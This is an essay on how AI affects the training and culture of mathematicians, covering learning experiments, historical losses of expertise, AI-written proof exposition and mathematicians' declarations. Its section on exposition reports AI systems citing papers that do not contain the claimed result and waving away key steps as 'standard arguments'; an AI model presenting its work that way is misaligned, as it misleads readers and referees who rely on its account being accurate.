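The experiment closest to the training of mathematicians took place in a Carnegie Mellon University course on logic, sets and writing proofs. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, gave 75 randomly chosen students access to an AI system after the first midterm and made 78 others wait until after the second. The system had a chatbot that would discuss any question and a tool that commented on a proof only after the student had written one. While only the first group had access, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On the second midterm, taken without AI, they scored about 2.5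 points lower, adjusted for earlier results. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data make a substantial benefit unlikely.

Once everyone had access, students who sent 100 more messages to the chatbot scored about three points lower on the following exam, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and confidence. This doesn't show that the chatbot lowered their scores, because struggling students may have asked for more help. Using the feedback tool was not linked to lower scores. Another weakness of the experiment is that the students who had to wait could still use other AI systems for their homework.

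The chatbot also made mistakes. One student was counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. The student chose the jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each, which gives 84,480 hands. The correct number is 103,776. The student's method leaves out hands such as two jacks, two kings and a three, but the chatbot wrongly suggested that the student had counted some hands twice. It ran on a model from 2024, and such mistakes are much less likely with current models.

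In Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes. The better controlled of the two experiments on fractions included 585 adults. Half could use GPT-5 for 11 problems, and then everyone had to solve three without it. People who had used AI solved 71% of these and the others 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The answer-seekers also skipped more problems. But participants chose how to use the AI, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers.

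Programmers had a similar experience with more advanced material. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 people who already knew the language Python to complete two short tasks with a library they had never used. Half of them had an AI assistant. It didn't make them significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards they scored about 4 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin also sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

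| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
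| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the people in them may have differed in other ways. Someone who asks about concepts may be a better learner to begin with.

All these experiments were short. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% compared with graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again compared with graph problems. A fall of that size would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 75%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn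 Less Using AI* points out that the researchers couldn't see whether any student was using AI, though it is hard to think of another explanation for the pattern. It adds that carefully designed AI tutors, which hold back answers until students have reasoned through a problem, have improved achievement in other experiments.

### Do these results apply to research students?

Most of the AI systems in these studies are now out of date, and none of the participants was learning to do research. They worked on problems with known answers for minutes or months, whereas a doctorate takes years. Much of what a doctoral student learns is how to choose a problem, when to abandon an approach and how to keep going when nothing works, and a test on fractions doesn't measure these skills.

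The researchers also tested people after they lost access to the AI, whereas a working mathematician will normally have it. A lower score without AI may not matter much if the aim is to get theorems proved, but it matters a great deal if the aim is for people to understand the proofs themselves.

For supervisors, the most useful finding is probably that the effect depends on how people use AI. People generally learned more when they made their own attempt or asked for an explanation than when they asked for the answer. Only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI, so the other studies provide weaker evidence. But the pattern is what one would expect, and Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, similarly tells young mathematicians that AI can be either very productive or very counterproductive for them.

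Research students may do better than the people in these studies because they have chosen the subject and want to understand it. But they may also be much more tempted than a student doing homework to hand a problem to AI, because they can be stuck for months rather than an evening, and the AI might solve it in an hour.

### Knowledge that experts haven't written down

Some of what a student learns over those months is tacit knowledge, know-how that experts use but have not written down and perhaps cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, said that we can know more than we can tell.

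In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Descriptions of the design were in print, but he found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working one.

Although a proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, experts also know where arguments of a certain kind tend to go wrong. In 1848 the geometer Jakob Steiner calculated that 7,776 conics (curves such as ellipses and hyperbolas) touch five given conics. Each given conic imposes a condition of degree 6, so he multiplied five 6s together. The correct number is 3,264. Steiner's calculation also counts straight lines taken twice, which the algebra treats as conics that touch every other conic.

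Geometers wrote this warning down long ago. But an experienced geometer may suspect that a new calculation is wrong before being able to say why. Students usually learn this kind of suspicion by making mistakes in front of someone who has it.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Between about 1885 and 1935, Italian mathematicians led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi classified the surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and often argued from a typical case and left out exceptions they believed were harmless. The best of them were usually right, but other mathematicians found it hard to tell which arguments to trust, and some of the Italians' later claims were false.

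Enriques and Severi, for example, both published geometric proofs of an important theorem about families of curves on a surface. Both proofs had gaps. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 using analysis, so it was known to be true, but Enriques and Severi went on arguing about the geometric proof for decades. David Mumford explained the theorem in purely algebraic terms in the 1960s, using methods that Alexander Grothendieck had just developed.

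Oscar Zariski had studied in Rome with the school's leaders, so he had every chance to learn its tacit knowledge. While writing a survey of their theory of surfaces, published in 1935, he became convinced that the whole subject needed new foundations, and he spent many years building them with modern algebra. He later said that he had lost the geometric paradise he had been living in. André Weil and then Grothendieck rebuilt the foundations in other ways. In the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira and a Moscow seminar led by Igor Shafarevich proved the classification of surfaces again, and most of what the Italians had believed turned out to be right.

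Some of the best mathematicians of the century needed about thirty years to recover the subject, even though the papers were in every good library. Mathematics gained more than it had lost, because the new methods also worked in number theory. A proof assistant would have found the gaps in the Italian proofs much sooner, but it couldn't have recorded the intuition that led people to so many true theorems despite those gaps.

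### Classical invariant theory

Classical invariant theory faded even though its theorems were correct. If you replace x with x + y in x² + 3xy + 2y², you get x² + 5xy + 6y². The coefficients have changed, but the square of the middle one minus four times the product of the other two is 1 in both cases. In the 19th century, mathematicians calculated quantities like this, called invariants, for more and more complicated polynomials.

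In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that the invariants of a polynomial of any given degree in two variables can all be built from a finite list, and he showed how to calculate the list. In 1890 David Hilbert extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a short argument that proved a finite list exists without producing it. Mathematicians often say that Hilbert killed invariant theory by solving its main problem.

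The sociologist Charles Fisher questioned this story in the 1960s. Mathematicians kept publishing papers on invariants well after Hilbert's work, and Fisher thought it mattered more that they had trained too few successors. If he was right, this is a small historical example of what Gowers fears, since the subject still had plenty of questions but too few people who had been taught to care about them.

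Mathematicians returned to invariant theory when they needed it for other work. In 1965 Mumford used Hilbert's ideas to classify geometric objects. In 1984 Joseph Kung and Gian-Carlo Rota published a modern account of the symbolic method, a shorthand that 19th-century experts used fluently but many later readers found baffling. This was nearly a century after Hilbert's theorem, but for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to revive the old methods.

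### The classification of finite simple groups

By the classification theorem, every finite simple group (a building block of symmetry) belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The original proof fills more than 10,000 pages of journal articles by about a hundred mathematicians.

In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for proving the theorem. In 1983 he announced that the proof was complete, but the case of the quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004, when Aschbacher was 60, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

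Calegari calls the classification a huge success in many ways, but also a failure, because much of the interest in the subject cooled once the famous problem was gone. Most mathematicians turned to other things, though very rich questions about finite groups remained, including John Conway's favorite, why the Monster exists at all. Calegari offers this as a warning about the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies probability, found claimed solutions in the release to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari suggests that people in such fields may feel as a group theorist would have felt in 1970 if someone had printed the classification on smudgy paper and scattered it over the office floor.

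Group theorists saw the danger early. In the 1980s Gorenstein began work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a second-generation proof, a single connected account they expected to run to about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the first volume came out in 1994. In 2015 *Scientific American* described the remaining experts as aging mathematicians racing to save the proof before they died. By 2023 the project had published ten volumes and still wasn't finished.

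Calegari thinks that mathematicians need to do this kind of work now, though it would be fairly thankless if it were all they had to do. He also thinks they have a responsibility not to declare a subject finished when its famous problem is solved. With the AI-written formalization of the classification, nobody has to depend on aging experts any longer to know that the theorem is true. But a young mathematician who wants to know why the proof takes the route it does would still do much better to ask Lyons or Solomon.

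Mathematicians never stopped using the theorem. Many apply it by checking a statement for each group on the list, without knowing the proof that the list is complete. So people can stop understanding a proof even as its theorem becomes more useful, and this may well happen to theorems that machines have proved.

### How quickly does understanding fade?

Interest can disappear much faster than expertise. Graduate students stopped entering Thurston's field of foliations within a couple of years, and the classification of finite simple groups lost much of its audience soon after 1983. A field that stops attracting students may still look healthy until its experts retire, and by then it is late to start training replacements.

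Recovery was slow in each case, but the times aren't directly comparable. Aschbacher and Smith had to prove something that nobody had fully proved before. The second-generation proof has taken about 40 years, with help from people who had worked on the original. Algebraic geometers replaced the foundations of their subject rather than just relearning what the Italians knew. Sadhukhan, in his essay for Proofs and Prompts, argues that it is far easier to keep a community of mathematicians healthy than to restore one after it has declined. The slow progress of the second-generation proof supports his view, since that work began while most of the original experts were alive.

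These cases also ended fairly well. Historians know about invariant theory and the Italian school partly because later mathematicians wanted them back, and other subjects may have been lost without anyone missing them. None of the three fields ever lost all its experts, so recovering one from papers alone could be much harder.

The people who rescued these subjects had also trained in related fields that were doing well. Zariski could turn to modern algebra because others had just developed it, and Mumford came to invariants from a thriving school of geometry. AI now affects nearly every field of mathematics at once. If several related fields stop training people at the same time, there may be nobody in them who knows enough to help a declining subject.

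## Could AI do the explaining, and would people still need to understand?

Gowers proposes that mathematicians give most of the credit for an AI proof to the person who explains it, but he then questions his own proposal. He asks why a future "ChatGPT 8.2" couldn't talk briefly with you about your background and tastes, then write the ideal textbook just for you. He thinks people will probably remain better at choosing and arranging the material for a little while, but he doesn't assume that AI could never learn to do it. If it does, people will no longer be needed to explain the proofs, and it becomes less obvious why anyone should spend years learning how.

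### From a formal proof to an exposition

For every whole number n, 30 divides n⁵ − n. For example, 7⁵ − 7 is 16,800, or 560 × 30. A computer can prove this for every n by checking the 30 possible remainders when n is divided by 30, but that proof doesn't explain much.

To turn the 30-case proof into an exposition, a writer can start by grouping the steps into lemmas. A number is divisible by 30 if it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5, so three lemmas can replace the 30 cases, and they need only 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 checks. The writer can also cut detours. If the computer proved that n⁵ and n end in the same digit, the writer can leave that out, because it just combines the lemmas for 2 and 5.

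Then the writer looks for an idea that the lemmas share, which here is Fermat's little theorem: if a prime p doesn't divide n, then nᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So if p − 1 divides 4, then n⁴ also leaves remainder 1, and n⁵ leaves the same remainder as n. This works for 2, 3 and 5 because 1, 2 and 4 all divide 4. If p does divide n, it also divides n⁵ − n.

The right level of detail depends on the reader. A number theorist needs only the remark that p − 1 divides 4 for these three primes, while a beginner may want to see the ten checks first.

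AI systems can now do much of this for large collections of Lean code. *MerLean* (2026) describes one built for the theory of quantum computation. The system maps which results depend on which, then produces an online guide to the map and a textbook-style account for readers who don't know Lean. It also highlights any assumption that the code leaves unproved. An LLM writes the account from the code, without access to the original paper.

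*AIProver* (2026) explains why LLMs translate Lean into prose more reliably than prose into Lean. A formal statement includes every assumption, and a formal proof names each fact it uses, so the LLM only has to put these into words. To translate prose into Lean, it has to guess what the author left out, such as that a set is not empty.

But formal proofs don't show which parts of an argument matter most, which are new and which are routine. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that a convincing argument usually has a narrative that tells readers this. Fermat's theorem appears nowhere in the 30 cases, so whoever writes the exposition has to recognize it.

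People still take part in the best-documented cases. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle used Lean to solve open problems from a well-known collection in group theory. The researchers turned the code into ordinary prose and sent both versions to reviewers, the collection's editors, and the people who had proposed the problems. Once they accepted a solution, the researchers polished the prose and extracted reusable results, partly by hand and partly with Aristotle.

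### An earlier program that wrote like a person

Gowers worked on readable machine proofs long before LLMs could write them. In 2013 he and Mohan Ganesalingam, a linguist and mathematician, presented a program that solved simple exercises using only steps a person would find natural and then wrote up its solutions in English.

One exercise was to prove that the overlap of two open sets is open. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that also lies in the set. The program took a point in both sets, noted how much room the point had in each, and chose the smaller amount.

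Gowers put five such theorems on his blog, each with one proof by an undergraduate, one by a doctoral student and one by the program. He first asked readers what they thought of the writing, without mentioning a computer, and none of the comments suggested that anyone suspected one. When he then asked them to pick out the program's proofs, roughly half typically succeeded, compared with the third expected from guessing.

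This result was impressive, but the experiment tested whether the writing seemed human, not whether anyone learned more from it. The exercises were also easy. Still, the program had an advantage over today's LLMs because its write-up followed the steps it had actually used to find the proof.

### How well does AI explain mathematics now?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on a July lecture, Tao (2026) concludes that AI tools have "a decidedly mixed record" at explaining proofs. Their explanations have nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but often dwell on trivialities and rush past or even obscure the newest and most interesting steps. They also frequently fail to relate a result to earlier work or give the overview that would help a reader decide whether to keep reading.

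Referees found similar faults in a test by First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems attempted ten problems, seven of which received at least one acceptable solution. In many write-ups, the systems explained the routine parts in meticulous detail but skipped over the hardest steps. In some, they said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

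First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written what. First Proof (2026) announced these results for two of the systems:

| | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Solutions with adequate citations | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
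| Cost | $1,888 | $36 |

ProofCouncil is software that calls several models, including Astra, many times. A third of its solutions still got a negative average score for exposition, and First Proof called the writing "generally weak" overall. So the best system was much better at solving research problems than at explaining its solutions.

However, the systems had to find a proof and write it up in one attempt, and nobody could ask them to clarify anything. An AI tutor that answers questions might do much better. The announcement also gives no exposition scores for human authors, some of whom write badly too.

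Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, often uses LLMs to explain unfamiliar mathematics and finds this useful. But in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) is much less impressed by their longer expositions, in which each paragraph looks reasonable but the whole "goes nowhere". Elementary details get several paragraphs, while the main point is hidden in a turn of phrase. He hasn't seen much evidence that models can decide which results a paper should be organized around.

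These weaknesses may not last, but progress is slow partly because clarity is hard to score automatically. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) rates a rewritten Lean proof by averaging three percentages: how much shorter it is, how much less work Lean does to process it, and how many of the required versions of Lean accept it. Suppose an AI replaces a proof of 200 words and symbols with `by grind`, and Lean does the same amount of work. The score rises from 33 to 66, although readers can no longer see the argument. The scoring program also deletes comments before measuring length, so a sentence explaining the main idea adds nothing to the score. This is a sensible way to measure efficient code, but it doesn't reward writing for people.

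Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. Human authors who struggled with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. Readers can use this "natural friction", as he calls it, to see where to slow down, but an AI may make every step look equally easy.

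Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought out Bourgain's papers. Other readers may have given up, as many did with Thurston's papers on foliations. Friction probably helps most when it marks the difficult steps. An AI could be asked to mark them too, though it would have to identify which steps people find difficult.

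### How can a reader check an explanation?

An explanation can read well and still be wrong. An AI might explain that 30 divides n⁵ − n by claiming that, for any prime p, nᵖ − n is divisible by p(p + 1), which is 30 when p = 5. This gives the right number and sounds like a theorem. But for p = 7 it implies that 56 always divides n⁷ − n, and 2⁷ − 2 = 126 is not a multiple of 56. The explanation based on Fermat's little theorem gives 42 instead, the product of the primes q for which q − 1 divides 6 (2, 3 and 7), and 126 is 3 × 42. A reader can discover the mistake by trying another exponent, but Lean's check would not reveal it because it covers only the theorem about n⁵ − n.

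According to *AIProver*, prose written from Lean mostly goes wrong by omitting something or drifting from the original wording. For example, changing "prime" to "odd" in "for every prime p, p divides nᵖ − n" makes the statement false, because 9 doesn't divide 2⁹ − 2 = 510. The system uses a second model to compare each draft with the Lean code. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find errors in an AI argument, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement between models as independent confirmation, because they can make the same mistakes.

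A stricter test is to translate the explanation back into Lean, step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) does this for written proofs in Euclidean geometry. The system divides a proof into segments and formalizes each one, instead of letting Lean find any proof that works. If the written argument has a gap, formalizing it this way shows where. The false claim about p(p + 1) would fail as soon as the system tried to prove it.

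Other tools help readers compare prose with code. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses a model to label how closely a statement in a paper matches one in Lean, from exact to partial to no reliable match. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) uses a Lean translation to let readers explore a written proof.

Emphasis is much harder to check. An account that spends three pages on divisibility by 2 and half a sentence on Fermat's theorem may contain no false statement, so Lean would not flag an error. A number theorist would notice the problem immediately, but a newcomer probably wouldn't. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check the details. AI-written mathematics can look flawless even when it contains basic mistakes, so readers can't rely on clumsy writing as a warning sign.

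### What would be lost if few people understood?

Gowers thinks mathematics would lose something important as a collective endeavor even if AI overcame all these problems and could give anyone an excellent explanation of any theorem. If everyone learned different pieces of mathematics from a personal textbook, people would have less to discuss. He adds that a benign LLM could deliberately teach many people the same pieces, but an LLM capable of such social engineering would raise its own safety issues.

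Discussion is useful as well as enjoyable. Someone who learned the theorem about n⁵ − n through Fermat's theorem can help a colleague who wants to know about n⁷ − n, which someone who knows it only as ten checks can't easily do. When people share ideas and names for them, one person's insight is available to the rest, even if nobody thought to ask for it.

Idrissi accepts that AI may eventually make fewer mistakes than people on some tasks, but asks how anyone would know whether that was still true if people stopped checking. A system might behave differently after an update or on a new subject. He therefore wants independent audits to continue, both to find errors and to keep the evidence for trusting AI up to date. Lean already does much of this checking for formal proofs, but it doesn't check explanations of them.

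In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that the need for human understanding extends beyond mathematics. He says that society used to need mathematically trained people to build complex systems and will now need them to keep humans in charge of machines. People can't govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone accepts the machines' output blindly. He uses the term "defense in depth" for having mathematicians, and many other people comfortable with mathematics, throughout government, industry and daily life.

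Suppose an AI recommends screening everyone for a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a test that is right 99% of the time. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also wrongly identifies 999 healthy people as ill. A positive result is therefore right only about 9% of the time. An AI could explain this very well, but an official would have to know enough to ask for the explanation.

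### Is access to good explanations enough?

Mathematicians already use theorems from other fields without knowing the proofs, which they look up or ask someone about when they need to. A good AI explainer would make this easier, especially for people with no expert nearby. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, says mathematicians can now have a "Socratic dialogue with the entire mathematical literature" and may even hope to overcome the extreme specialization of their subject. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Juhász says the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

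Someone who holds this view can answer each of the arguments above. People with different textbooks could still talk to one another, with an AI translating between their versions if necessary. A few specialists in each field could audit explanations for everyone else, much as a few engineers inspect the bridges that everyone uses. Braverman's argument mainly supports widespread mathematical competence, since an official who questions a screening program needs to understand probability, not theta lifts. Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at only about 8,000, so most of the people in his line of defense would have to have other jobs.

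If these answers are right, society needs fewer experts, but it still needs some. In *Opinion 196* (2026), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicts that very soon people will do mathematics only for fun, apart from about fifty professional "math grandmasters" who compete in tournaments. Fifty people could hardly audit explanations in every branch of mathematics. Even a few hundred auditors would need students to replace them and colleagues to argue with, so the access view still depends on some of the culture that Gowers wants to save.

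Explanations on demand also don't guarantee understanding. In several of the experiments on learning, people who had used AI did worse on their own afterwards, particularly if they had asked it for answers. A personal textbook might avoid this by making readers work through problems, but they would have to want to do the work.

Finally, access can be expensive or disappear. Gualtieri fears that the leading American AI companies want to privatize scientific inquiry and sell it by subscription. Mathematicians can partly protect themselves with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. But in the October test, First Proof found major errors in every solution by the one system built on such a model. The test measured proving more than explaining, so an open-weight model might teach better than these results suggest. Even so, people who relied on a company's best model to understand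 mathematics would have had a much weaker replacement if they had lost access that month.

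## What do mathematicians want to preserve, and where do they disagree?

Mathematicians disagree about what they want from mathematics. Some would be content with good explanations on demand, while others fear for its culture. In 2026, many wrote down what they wanted to preserve. The two best-known statements are a June declaration endorsed by the International Mathematical Union (IMU) and a letter that 25 Fields medalists published in September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

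### The Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration came out of a conference in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. One of them was Bartosz Naskręcki, who later made the atlas of the Riemann proof. The declaration lists five values, which in shortened form are:

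1. Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also show why their conclusions are true.
2. Every result has authors, who take the credit and answer for its correctness.
3. Anyone can in principle check and understand an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematics produces understanding and judgment in people as well as results, and mathematicians choose their own questions.

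According to the declaration, AI threatens all five. Models write plausible arguments that may be wrong, and they reuse published ideas without citing them. Employers and funders may reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would hurt people who can't get the best systems or don't want to use them. Companies announce results in press releases before experts can judge them. Researchers may also drift toward questions that suit machines and away from those experts consider important.

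Six months later, some of these threats look smaller and others larger. Lean can now establish whether a long machine-made proof is correct, as long as someone checks the statement. The Riemann proof meets part of the third value unusually well, because anyone can download the code and verify it with a free checker in about three minutes. But nobody can yet understand the whole proof that way. The declaration's advice to policymakers not to "believe the hype" has held up worst, because companies' systems went on to solve several of the most famous problems in mathematics, though the companies still have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

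The IMU's endorsement made the declaration the closest thing mathematics has to an official position, though not a unanimous one. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, says AI offers fantastic possibilities as an honest research assistant, but she calls this only a small part of what is going on and the rest "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

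### Mathematics as a gift

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, helped write the declaration and gave his own reasons in an essay for Boston Review that June. He describes mathematical research as one of the last examples of unalienated labor, a Marxist term for work that still belongs to the people who do it. Mathematicians do it because they like it, and they give away what they find. A proof or definition that nobody may share doesn't count as mathematics, so Harris calls the subject a gift economy.

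He contrasts this with an email his department received in January. The company Handshake AI offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. The researchers would supply expertise that took them decades to acquire, and whichever firm had commissioned the project would own the results. Harris also told AFP, in *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), that the main AI labs were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment.

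Harris objects to mechanized mathematics because it treats reasoning as the whole subject. He likes Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof "makes us wiser", and points out that a proof checker can guarantee that an argument is correct without making anyone wiser. He also thinks understanding depends on a shared culture, so translating a machine's output into English isn't enough. Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told him that people tend to assume a colleague's proof was offered in good faith, because the colleague has a reputation to lose. A machine has no reputation to lose and can keep producing wrong proofs forever.

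Harris's essay describes a nightmare that many mathematicians share, in which a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis marks the final defeat of human understanding. The real proof was 17 times as long, but people could explain its plan within two weeks, so the nightmare hasn't come true, at least not in that form. Harris's point about culture still holds up fairly well, because the people best placed to explain the proof had already spent years among other number theorists.

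It's less clear why anyone else should pay for mathematicians to do what they like. Harris doesn't call for a ban on AI, and he praises small projects, including one that used a hundred-line program written on a laptop. But a taxpayer who isn't a mathematician could accept everything he says about the pleasures of the work and still prefer to pay for theorems, even if AI proves them.

### The Fields medalists' letter

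The letter Terence Tao posted on his blog, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), relies less on what mathematicians enjoy. It argues that famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses". Solving one was a sure sign that somebody had a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into a textbook any student could read. Solving problems was a good proxy for understanding as long as it was hard to find a solution without the idea. AI companies can now get solutions directly, and they often announce them before anyone has isolated the methods or credited earlier work. The day before the letter came out, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that solving a problem this way comes "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located".

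The medalists add that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They give no example, but William Thurston's rapid early results on foliations drove students away from the field. The same thing didn't happen in his next subject, where he explained more and published less, so speed isn't the whole explanation.

More than 7,200 mathematicians signed the letter within five days. Tao supported it, although he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. Howlett reports that Tao later had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and thought companies had become too focused on a race for powerful, autonomous systems.

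The computer scientist Amit Sahai writes that the AI systems he has worked with are already producing beautiful new ideas. His essay doesn't mention the letter, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the phrase "true/false statements". Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medalists that mathematics is about understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts he points out that departments count papers and citations, and he thinks it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He was most disappointed that 25 of the most influential people in the subject proposed no change to those rewards.

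In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026) disputes the letter's claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". He agrees that AI companies don't pursue understanding, but says the same of mathematicians. His examples come mostly from the field that includes the Navier–Stokes equations. One is Karen Uhlenbeck, who was told when she looked for a job around 1970 that people did not hire women, and who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize. Pachter also finds it ironic that the medalists complained about rushed announcements in a letter they had released in a hurry.

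Doğan and Pachter make it harder to talk about preserving mathematical culture as a whole, because some of its habits helped cause the problem. They don't refute the letter's main argument, though, since a community with a poor record can still lose something valuable.

### An economy of theorems

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, had made a similar criticism in April. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) distinguishes "official math", the formal system in which people derive theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition that lets them invent such systems and navigate them. Bessis argues that mathematicians reward official math and are embarrassed to talk about secret math.

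A change of mathematical language can replace several theorems with one, without requiring a difficult proof. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi had separate rules for equations like x² + 10x = 39, x² + 21 = 10x and x² = 3x + 4 because he didn't use negative numbers. With negative numbers, all three have the form x² + bx + c = 0, and one formula solves them.

Bessis gives the example of a paper he never submitted to a journal. It contains the theorem he ranks as his second best, which took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people. But his reputation came from using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture "a social parasite of the much better mathematician"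 who wrote the definitions.

Benjamin Collas makes much the same point in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), describing theorems as the residue of mathematical work, not its product. On this view, AI has automated a real but narrow part of mathematics, and the danger is that outsiders, who have only heard about the theorems, will conclude that it has automated all of it.

Yet Bessis's story can also be read as a defense of theorems. Anyone can propose a definition, and most new definitions lead nowhere. His turned out to be good partly because it settled a conjecture that other people already cared about. Theorems were a crude measure of understanding, but they were hard to fake, and it isn't obvious what could replace them. Mathematicians also can't count on definitions remaining a human specialty. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász observes that people started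 calling problems mere proxies for theories once AI had become good at problems, and he warns that AI may soon be good at theories too. The timing is a fair reason to suspect some of the people who say this, but not the idea itself, which Thurston published in 1994.

### Are open problems a resource to protect?

Tao (2026) fears that mathematicians could run short of good problems. In September, he wrote that AI was mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". He acknowledges that anybody can make up a new problem, such as finding the digit of π in position 10^10^10, but most made-up problems have no connection to anything else, or are so easy or so hard that nobody learns from trying them.

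Mathematicians need a sense of what is just out of reach to find good problems. Tao argues that AI has made this much harder to judge because there is no clear boundary between what it can and can't do, and companies don't disclose their models' failures. OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried before the October release. A list of the problems where it made no progress might be more useful to someone choosing a research topic than many of the solutions.

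Tao also expects people to stop talking about their ideas. He says even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. OpenAI's model needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem. A human rival who overheard a promising idea would probably have needed months, giving the people who had it time to finish.

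Juhász thinks the open community that people are mourning never quite existed. The history of mathematics is full of scooping, and he always thinks twice before discussing a project with others. Mathematicians accused OpenAI of failing to give proper credit and respect confidentiality over Navier–Stokes. Juhász doesn't excuse the company's conduct, but says such conduct is more common than mathematicians like to admit.

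He is even less sympathetic to anyone who wants to reserve problems for people. He compares them to researchers who, if AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, would object because they valued the slow process of running experiments. If the problems mathematicians study matter to the public, he argues, nobody should delay the solutions, and if they don't, the public might ask why it pays for them. He also compares people who would exclude AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and argues that the real point of travel is the scenery. Neither the Leiden Declaration nor the medalists' letter calls for such a ban, so he is arguing against a more extreme position than theirs.

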